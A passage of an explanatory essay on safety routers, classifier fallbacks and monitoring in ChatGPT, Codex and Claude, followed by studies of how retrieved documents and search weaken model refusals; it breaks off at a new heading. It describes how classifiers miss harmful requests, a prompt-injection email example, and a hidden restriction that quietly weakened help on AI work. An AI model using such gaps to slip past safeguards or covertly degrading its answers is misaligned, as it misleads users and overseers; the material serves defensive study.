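The programmer Mike Hearn thought this leaned too heavily on evaluations. In a comment reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, he pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known right answer. He was discussing the compiler bug, but the point applies at least as well to a routing rule, where the right answer is easy to state. However, the change that deleted Claude's reasoning passed Anthropic's unit tests, presumably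 because none covered a session that was resumed after an idle hour and then continued.

Indirect evidence suggests that checks on the servers improved. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was able to confirm immediately that its API and the servers running the models were unaffected, but it did not explain how. Those checks did not cover the harness, much as xAI's safeguards for its prompt file had not covered the surrounding code.

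Anthropic's promises in April 2026 concerned the harness. More of its staff would use the exact public build, and every change to Claude Code's system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence would get a longer trial and a gradual release. The company also promised better tools for auditing prompt changes, a developer account on X to explain its decisions, and an automated code reviewer with access to more of the company's code. This last promise came from a retrospective test in which Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when it was also given the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but engineers already knew the change was faulty, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound changes.

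The developer account was in use from the start. For the rest, the best public evidence is Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. They said that the system prompt now has an owner who must approve every change, and that different models get different prompts. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds the change to a test set for the automated reviewer. Asked whether they could be sure that a prompt change improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". She added that the team was still building tests for behaviour that users complain about.

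This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic tightened its control of prompts, although it comes from the company's own staff. It is much weaker evidence about employees' use of the public build. Wu said that new features still go to employees first, and Anthropic has not published how many employees otherwise run the same version as customers or how long its trial periods last.

Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a public catalogue of the prompts in Claude Code, listed 515 prompts in June 2026. Its change log lets outsiders see whether Anthropic has removed a particular line. The log would not have exposed the deleted reasoning, which was caused by a setting attached to each request, or the misrouting, which happened on Anthropic's servers.

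A much larger prompt change followed in July 2026. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Shihipar writes that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". He explains that some of the old constraints were meant to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files, and that newer models can rely on their own judgement. He may well be right, and Anthropic has tested more than coding. Wu told Willison that outside testers had used malicious inputs and hidden instructions to attack auto mode, which spares users from approving each step. But Anthropic has not published how often Claude Code with the shorter prompt deletes files it should have kept.

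## Routers used as safeguards in ChatGPT, Codex and Claude

In 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic and OpenAI also move requests between models on purpose. They first did this to save time and money, and since September 2025 they have also done it for safety. When a router is used for safety, a fault in it can leave a person in distress with a less careful model, or give someone planning a break-in help from a more capable one.

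### ChatGPT: from hard questions to sensitive ones

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 as several models under a single name. Fortune (2025) reported that a router switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so reserving it for hard questions saves computing power. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune that the idea of combining models dates from around 2018. He added that OpenAI might already have used a router with GPT-4 and that outsiders had no way to tell.

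GPT-5's router broke on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). To users, the router fault looked like a bad model. Altman promised to adjust when the router switched, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning manually. Later that month, users could choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

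That outage seems to have reduced quality rather than safety. In September, OpenAI began testing what it called safety routing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post reproduced in another note by Willison (2025) that when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Turley compared this with the way OpenAI already routed questions that needed more thought.

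The comparison describes the software fairly, but routers fail differently in the two uses. If the August outage had happened in October, messages from people in distress would presumably have stayed with the default model. That model would still have produced fluent replies, so no one could have learned from the users or an error log that a safeguard was missing.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, and made GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, their default. The release note, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, says the purpose was to "maximise choice". Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports OpenAI's reason as greater control for users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest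 Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting. Both explanations could be true. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, WIRED had spotted the change, which affected hundreds of millions of people.

The argument that users can choose their own model is reasonable for someone with a hard maths problem, but weaker for someone in distress, who may be very unlikely to open a menu and pick a more careful model. The quoted reason covers only hard questions, but the safety routing could also send messages to reasoning models, so it needed a check when the routing for hard questions was removed. That check might well have supported OpenAI's decision. If the new default model handles sensitive conversations as well as the old reasoning model did, users lose nothing when those conversations stay there.

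A user's choice can also fail to take effect. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened two of ChatGPT's reasoning settings and mistakenly shortened a third, called Extended. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that it restored Extended on 4 February, so for 25 days people who chose that setting got less reasoning than they had asked for.

In March 2026 OpenAI made automatic switching a setting for subscribers on Plus and higher plans. The next day it introduced GPT-5.4 mini, which does not appear in the model menu, as a fallback for subscribers who had used up their allowance of the larger reasoning model. In October 2026 OpenAI began giving most subscribers GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chats, and Free and Go users GPT-6 Luna. Anyone reporting a safety test of "ChatGPT" therefore needs to state the plan, the settings and whether the account had reached its limit.

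### Codex: a switch that a user found in the logs

In February 2026, Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, ran on GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. It also used automated classifiers to detect traffic that looked risky and sent that traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

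Codex sends suspicious requests to a model that should be less able to help, whereas ChatGPT's safety routing sends sensitive messages to a model that should handle them better. If Codex switches models by mistake, a developer looking for holes in a login system gets a model that may find fewer of them.

Defensive security work often looks like an attack, and OpenAI expected some mistakes. It estimated that the checks would affect a very small share of traffic, but many checks applied to whole accounts, so a few suspicious requests could also change the model used for unrelated work. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. Meanwhile, affected users could regain the better model by proving their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

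On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower in the afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and posted an extract in *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that completed the response, although the user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. The user later commented that the switch had come back even after identity verification. This is one person's report, but the log is good evidence of which model answered.

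In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, other users complained about false alarms, and one accused the company of locking people out. A bug apparently caused some of the false alarms, in which case a more accurate classifier would not have prevented them.

OpenAI had published its rerouting policy, and its logs named the responding model. But it had switched the safeguard on before it finished the notices to users, which at first appeared only in a test version of the command-line program. Even a notice may not mention that a different model is responding. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes a banner that warns of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and says that responses may take longer. Someone who reads this will expect a delay, but has no reason to check the resulting code more carefully.

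The February arrangement is no longer in place. By June 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the title of a thread on its developer forum in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked for the return of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is unclear which model, if any, now takes over in Codex. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different safeguard for developers who call its models directly. When suspicious activity crosses a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews the activity. The company now classifies GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, so a failure to switch models could matter more than it did in February.

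### Claude: classifiers that read more than the question

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5. The company warned at the time that people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity if it had no safeguards. Classifiers therefore checked each request from the start, and Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

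Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. Almost one session in twenty could still have included a switch. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. This is a real advantage of fallbacks, because after a false alarm the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which lets the company use a more cautious classifier.

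Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because building a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic then consulted experts, rewrote the rules that define dangerous content and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests, which implies that most of the earlier switches were unnecessary by its own later standard.

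The drop doesn't measure missed switches, because a classifier that flagged less of everything would produce the same drop. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content and on research that could serve good or bad ends, but it gives no rate for the harmful requests that get through. Publishing the rate might help attackers a little, but without it outsiders can't judge whether the update kept the same protection.

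The current rules differ between models that users could easily take for near-identical versions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets them out for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

| What the classifier flags | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier offensive cybersecurity | may switch to Opus 4.8 | may switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | no switch | switches to Opus 5 |
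| Some work on building frontier language models | no switch | switches to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | blocks the request | blocks the request |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes switching for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

The classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier chats, connected services, web search results and files. If a manager asks Claude to summarise a folder of reports and one of them explains how an intruder got into the company's network, that report could trigger a switch to a weaker model, even though the manager typed nothing about hacking. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the manager changes it back, which may trigger the classifier again because the report is still in the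 conversation.

A fault in retrieval can also cause routing problems. If a search tool starts returning whole documents instead of short extracts, more of the results may contain text that a classifier flags, and the router may switch models more often even though it is working as designed. Only a trace that links each switch to the text that caused it would show that the search tool needs fixing.

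In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. They can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace of Anthropic warn in their guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and can leave out the fallback. The user then gets a refusal, which the API returns with status code 200, normally a sign of success. A monitor that counts error codes would therefore record every blocked request as successful.

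### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

Fable 5 also had a restriction that users could not see. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

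Fortune's accounts of the mechanism differ. Its first article says that the model still responded, but with interventions that made it less effective. A follow-up (Fortune, 2026) says that the program would default to a less capable model. Someone checking a log of model names could detect a switch to another model, but not a weakened version of the same one.

Anthropic defended the restriction by saying that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that the restriction avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Secrecy has some logic, since violators who see that a request was blocked can rephrase it. Critics replied that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He proposed that the company with the best model should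 stop using it for frontier AI work, while everyone else kept access.

On 10 June Anthropic ended the secrecy and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the decision but wanted the whole category of restrictions removed. Anthropic kept that category, and the similar classifiers on Opus 5.5 now cause a visible switch.

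The critics were right about the secrecy. A hidden restriction on 0.03% of requests also casts doubt on answers to many other requests, because a researcher who gets a poor answer about training code can't tell whether Claude made a mistake or Anthropic intervened. Anthropic also has other ways to make probing harder. It now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude has answered, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Some innocent users are charged too, although Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where false alarms are rarest.

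### How a switch distorts an evaluation

An evaluator who sends a question to one model and gets an answer from another may credit the score to the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers of Fable 5 ran into this problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index fell back to Opus 4.8, and it published a blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal by Fable 5 as a failure.

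On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first method gave a score of 93.18% and the second 55.56%. If both scores come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher one. The company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at the index would not have suspected that the model refused so many science questions.

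In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and in some it handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those it handed over. The handed-over tasks do not seem to have been harder, since GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% overall. The drop is more likely due to Opus 4.8 being the weaker model. Fable 5's combined score of 22.0% is a little puzzling, because weighting the two pass rates for 35% of tasks handed over would give about 21%.

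The problem is worse for tests of safety than for these tests of ability. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 dangerous biology questions to Fable 5 and the classifier diverts 990 of them to the fallback model. The share of harmful answers would then measure almost entirely the fallback's behaviour, because Fable 5 would have answered only ten questions. The tester should report how many questions the classifier caught, how the fallback answered those, and how Fable 5 answered the rest.

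Telling which model wrote each answer takes some care. Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer. The API adds a marker where a switch happens, but not to later turns that go straight to the fallback because of an earlier switch. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to use the record of which models ran on each turn, and warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong.

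Even correctly separated scores go out of date when the company changes a classifier. The June scores come from when Fable 5 blocked most biology questions, but since August many of those questions have reached the main model. An evaluation should therefore record the date and, if the company publishes it, the classifier version.

### Cost-saving routers and harmful requests

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested whether five routers built to save money would still send dangerous requests to the better model, since those requests need good judgement. Three were open-source routers trained on people's votes between pairs of model answers. The other two were commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's.

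The researchers sent 50 harmful prompts, apparently in three versions each, and counted how many went to the stronger model. The three open-source routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% there. The commercial router for Anthropic's models sent 10%, and the one for Meta's sent 69.3%. Random routing would have sent about half, so three of the five routers sent far fewer harmful prompts to the stronger model than chance would, one sent about as many, and one sent more.

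How much this matters depends on the weaker model. In the open-source tests, the weaker model was Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful prompt, while the stronger model, GPT-4o, refused all the undisguised ones. The 4% router would therefore have let through roughly 96% of the undisguised requests that GPT-4o would have refused. The same routing would be harmless if the small model refused as reliably as the large one. The models are now old and the counts are too small to rank routers, but the study shows that saving money and keeping people safe can be conflicting goals for a router.

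The usual routing formula helps explain why. The router maximises λQ − C, where Q is the quality of the answer, C is its cost and λ sets how much quality is worth, but the formula does not include harm. If the expensive model would only refuse, its answer may add too little quality to justify the cost. The three open-source routers sent nearly all simple arithmetic and coding problems to the expensive model, even though the cheap one could solve them, so they seem to have learned to route by broad subject instead of difficulty. The two commercial routers did this much less, especially with code. A company that uses such a router for safety has to add harm to the formula or put a separate classifier in front of the router.

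### Comparing a safety router with one good model

A company that builds a router for safety should ask whether the router beats always using the safest model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how one picks that model. Its main data came from HELM Safety, a public collection of test results, and covered 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. It measured harm as the share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

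Comparing a router with whichever single model caused the least harm in the test makes the router look worse than it is. Nobody can identify that model before launch, because the test results don't exist yet. A company has to pick the model that did best on earlier data and hope that it also does best on new requests. The router's makers also had only the earlier data.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured this benefit. When they split the requests at random, so that earlier and new requests came from the same categories, choosing in hindsight lowered harm by only 0.003 to 0.030. When the new requests came from categories absent from the earlier data, it lowered harm by 0.045 to 0.113, or 4.5 to 11.3 fewer harmful answers per 100 requests. Models have different weak spots, so the safest model for one category may be a poor choice for another.

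A run of the same comparison on unseen categories gives these shares of harmful answers:

| Models available | Safest model chosen in hindsight | Router | Safest model chosen on earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

The router does worse in every row than the single model chosen in hindsight, and slightly better than the one a company could really choose. On unseen categories, the router sent every request to that same model in 82% to 91% of the tests. Nearly all of its average gain came from sometimes picking a better single model, rather than from routing requests between models. Under random splits, the router did much better and beat even the model chosen in hindsight, by 0.015 to 0.036.

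A safety router is therefore useful when future dangerous requests resemble past ones, but its help would be most valuable against new kinds of danger. The size of the effect is uncertain. Only three of seven sets of safety tests met the statistical criterion that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and the effect was large only on HELM, where much of it came from a single category, copyright. With all 44 models, the largest figure, 0.113, also falls to 0.012 if only one of the two automated judges is used. Bhatti and Vaddina's advice to report both comparisons seems sound whatever the true size of the effect.

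Using one safe model for everything also has a drawback, because the model with the lowest harm among the 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Such refusals can themselves be harmful in a medical assistant, so a fair comparison has to count them.

### A decision made before the danger arrives

Many routers choose a model only once, based on the user's request. This works when the request itself is dangerous, but not when the danger arrives later in the result of a tool call. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise today's email, and one message contains text meant to make the assistant forward private files. The router chooses the model before the assistant opens the mailbox, and the request is the same whether or not the mailbox contains such a message. Even a perfect router could not detect the danger from the request alone.

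The router could still help a little by picking the model that copes best with hostile text in that sort of task. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated that on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which tool results contain such text, even a router that always chose the best model in advance would have lowered harm by only one to two percentage points. But one of the models was already almost perfectly safe, which left little to gain. Such a router could help more at a company whose models have different weaknesses, but the study has no natural data on that case.

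Anthropic checks everything that Opus 5 and 5.5 read, which avoids the timing problem because a classifier can react once the email is open. The drawback is false alarms like the one the manager's folder caused. Switching models late also leaves the fallback with whatever the first model has already done, such as half-finished edits or a sent file. The check therefore has to happen before any action that nobody can undo.

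### What to monitor

Wrong switches are the easiest to find because people complain about them. But complaints are an uneven measure, since users must know that a switch happened and the complaints come mainly from people whose work resembles an attack. A switch rate of 0.03% could mean that many people are occasionally inconvenienced or that a few lose access to the better model. Engineers should therefore count switches per account as well as per request, and regularly send harmless test requests from fields such as malware analysis and virology.

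Users rarely complain when a router should have switched them and didn't. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18 so that it could apply safeguards for teenagers. An adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age with a selfie, but a teenager mistaken for an adult has little reason to report the error. A hacker who is mistakenly given the stronger model has little reason to report it either.

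The total number of switches won't reveal this fault either. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 99 of these and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, which makes about 1,099 switches a day. If the classifier degrades and catches only 50 dangerous requests, the total falls to about 1,050, a drop of less than 5%. Chance alone moves such a count by about 33 on a typical day, so the graph would look normal even though the classifier catches only about half as many dangerous requests as before.

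Engineers would detect this quickly with probes. If they send 100 known dangerous requests through the live system each day, the number that the classifier catches would fall from about 99 to about 50. Some of the probes should put the dangerous text in a file or a search result, since a classifier that reads only the user's message would still do well on all the others. *False Floors* also suggests keeping some categories out of the classifier's training data and using them only for probes, because a good result on familiar categories is weak evidence about new ones.

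The fallback needs its own safety tests, using the requests it will actually receive. These are mostly flagged ones, so an average over ordinary traffic is a poor measure of its safety. Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs to model a system that handed a task to a fallback unless the first model had noticed something suspicious. The fallback handled 94% to 98% of tasks, so the system was only about as safe as the fallback. A company should repeat the fallback's safety tests whenever it switches to a different one. For example, when Anthropic began sending Fable 5's biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the results for Opus 4.8 couldn't show whether Opus 5 was a good choice.

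The tests should also cover what happens when the router or the fallback is unavailable. If the Claude API can't reach the fallback, it returns a refusal. That is sensible for a request about malware, but a person in distress should at least get a reply that points to help. Fallbacks for cost can also interfere with safety routing, so a tester could check whether a sensitive message still gets the more careful model after the user has reached a usage limit.

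Engineers should check that each switch is visible to the people who need to know about it. The system can record the requested model, the model that answered and the reason for any change without storing the conversation. A program could then compare these records with the notices that users saw and raise an alarm for any switch without a notice. The record should also list interventions that weaken a model without replacing it, because the model's name would stay the same.

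## Experiments on retrieval and refusal

Retrieval can change what a model refuses by changing only its input, whereas a router changes which model answers. The basic experiment asks the same model the same harmful questions with and without retrieved documents. A judge, usually another model, then decides which answers are unsafe.

This comparison shows whether adding retrieval changes safety, but not whether worse retrieval changes it further or whether retrieval sometimes makes an answer safer by supplying a warning or a correct fact. Researchers have often measured the effect of adding retrieval, less often the effect of making it worse, and hardly ever its benefits for safety.

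### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In April 2025, An, Zhang and Dredze drew attention to the problem in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, including Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and, for each question, picked five using BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. They instructed the model to use only these five paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the answers.

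Eight of the eleven models became much less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave them in all 16 risk categories, up from 7.

Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the paragraphs themselves might have been to blame. To check, the researchers had two models judge the paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe answers for some of the models:

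| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Models gave far more unsafe answers when the documents were unsafe, although the questions may explain part of the difference, since most of the unsafe sets concerned malware. More surprisingly, safe documents also made most models less safe.

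An and colleagues also report that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed safe documents. The share is high because nearly all the documents were safe, not because safe documents are more dangerous than unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 questions, about 947 would retrieve safe documents and 53 unsafe ones. At the rates in the table, about 75 unsafe answers would follow safe documents and about 17 would follow unsafe ones, so the safe documents would account for roughly four in five. If half the document sets had been unsafe and the model had behaved the same way, the share would have been 20%. The 7.9% rate of unsafe answers after safe documents is therefore a better measure of how the model handles such documents, because the 81.8% also depends on Wikipedia and the search method.

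The researchers read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a text about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own memory, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a relevant document makes the topic look acceptable to the model, and that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

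Gemma-7B seems to be an exception in the table, but it appeared safe partly because it was bad at using documents for any purpose. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, usually on the grounds that the documents contained nothing relevant.

### Dangerous information, related topics or longer text

In An and colleagues' experiment, a single search determined the topic, content and length of what the model read, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated them in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing the documents in advance. Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on related subjects that did not contain the answer, and with random harmless articles. For a question about a roadside bomb, the related articles included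 one on blast walls, and the random ones included one on climate change and birds.

The conditions test three explanations. If dangerous information is the cause, only the article with the answer should make the model less safe. If the topic alone is enough, related articles should too. If long inputs weaken safety training whatever they contain, the random articles should have the same effect.

The main test used 346 questions in 20 categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them from Wikipedia articles so that each had a known answer, and another model checked that the related articles did not contain that answer. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters produced 6,920 answers. This study used three judges, where An and colleagues had used one, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two judges flagged it.

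All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had the article containing the answer. With related articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often than without documents, and Qwen clearly more often. Every model behaved most safely with random articles.

The share of harmful questions that a model answered correctly, a separate measure, varied widely with the documents it was given. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% correctly without documents, 41.3% with documents containing the answer, 4.3% with related articles and 0.3% with random ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's figures, in the same order, were 15.9%, 82.9%, 17.3% and 2.3%. Since the related articles did not contain the answers, most of Qwen's 17.3% must have come from its own memory. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical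 agent when it had no documents, but when given documents it said they lacked the information and then explained anyway.

The evidence against length as the cause is less clear than the design suggests. In the only example the paper gives in full, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the related ones about 33,900, so the random condition may not have been a strong test of long inputs. But the article with the answer has only about 9,200 characters in that example, and articles of that kind did the most harm. Length therefore can't be the main explanation, though it could still make the effect of a dangerous topic worse. An and colleagues found that one paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs tended to make it less safe.

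The instructions also differed. Models without documents were told to answer from their own knowledge, while models with documents were told to use only those documents. A model that follows the second instruction will respond to a question about bombs by saying that the articles it received about birds don't help. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted such replies separately from safety refusals, and found that the replies became more common as the documents became less relevant. Harm was therefore low in the random condition partly because the models lacked useful material, and this would change as soon as the search found some.

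The study confirms that a model's safety without retrieval is a poor guide to its safety with retrieval. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with either related or answer-bearing ones. The study also narrows An and colleagues' main finding, because documents without the answer made only some models less safe. The two studies used different models and questions, and they defined safe documents differently. An and colleagues counted a document as safe if the judges did not flag it as harmful, while the related articles in the later study had to lack the answer. An ordinary encyclopedia article can seem harmless and still answer a dangerous question, so some of Llama-3-8B's 7.9% may have come from useful information that the judges missed.

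Among the five newer models, those that did better on harmless questions gave fewer correct answers to harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). This runs against An and colleagues' suggestion that models which are better at using documents might also be more dangerous with them, but with only five models the correlation could easily be chance.

### Pages that warn against the request

If documents can weaken refusals, one might hope that pages arguing against the harmful act would strengthen them. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this with 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages. They rated each page from strongly opposed to the act to directly helpful for it, and had eight open models fetch a page and then respond. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The averages were:

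| What the model read | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| Relevant page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant page helping with the act | 2.91 |

The opposing pages did less harm than the helpful ones but more than no page at all. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat but wrote a detailed one after reading a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens, which covered only evacuation and reporting.

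Nawal and colleagues think that a page on a dangerous subject activates information about that subject already stored in the model. Three results support this. The harmful details in the model's answers were often missing from the page, hiding the page's subject-specific words restored refusals, and unrelated pages did not increase harmful answers. This is better evidence than An and colleagues had for the same idea, because Nawal and colleagues changed the text and observed the effect. However, opposing and helpful pages also differ in length, source and vocabulary, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a page's attitude.

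The average of 2.25 depends heavily on one family of models. Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen 2.5, and opposing pages raised their scores by about 0.70 on average, and the other four models' scores by 0.20. Three of the eight also appear in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, and the two studies agree on them. Qwen-2.5-7B became much less safe after reading related text that did not help with the request, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B changed little. This therefore seems to be a real weakness of certain models rather than a general effect of retrieval.

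Among closed models, opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Even a small average rise can matter, depending on how it is spread across requests. A rise of 0.08 could mean that 8 requests in 100 went up by one point, or that 2 in 100 went from complete refusal to complete compliance.

Fetching a page also contributed. Across all kinds of relevant pages, the mean score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request. It was 2.47 when the same text was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in the next message. The researchers suggest that a model that has already started on a request by fetching something is less likely to refuse it. Adding a harmless message beforehand produced only about a third of the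 improvement, so the extra turn alone does not explain it. The effect was small and reversed for one closed model, DeepSeek-V3.

### Agents that choose their own searches

Agents, which decide whether to search and what to search for, also refuse less often. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models alone, with Wikipedia search and with web search. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% alone and 85% with Wikipedia. The refusal rate of Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 55% in one of the two web agents. Instructing the agents to consider safety before searching and again before answering usually reversed part of the drop.

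*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search. Further training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions raised the rate to as much as three times that of the original model. An engineer who improves a search agent this way could therefore weaken its refusals without changing anything labelled as safety.

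Zhan and colleagues also found that answers were more often harmful when the agent had searched, and most often when the search query was unsafe. This alone doesn't show that searching causes harm, because a model that was going to comply anyway is also more likely to search. Nawal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, since it varied only when the model fetched the page. When Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with rewards for safe queries and safe answers as well as correct ones, its harmful answers fell by more than 90%, with about the same accuracy on ordinary questions.

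An agent may also retrieve records of its own earlier work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which such records turned a safe response into an unsafe one, even though the earlier tasks were harmless. For example, an agent might reuse a record of lighting something in a household task where a flame is dangerous. The records describe actions to take and give little indication that the agent could refuse, but a filter for harmful content would not flag them.

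### Whether worse retrieval makes answers less safe

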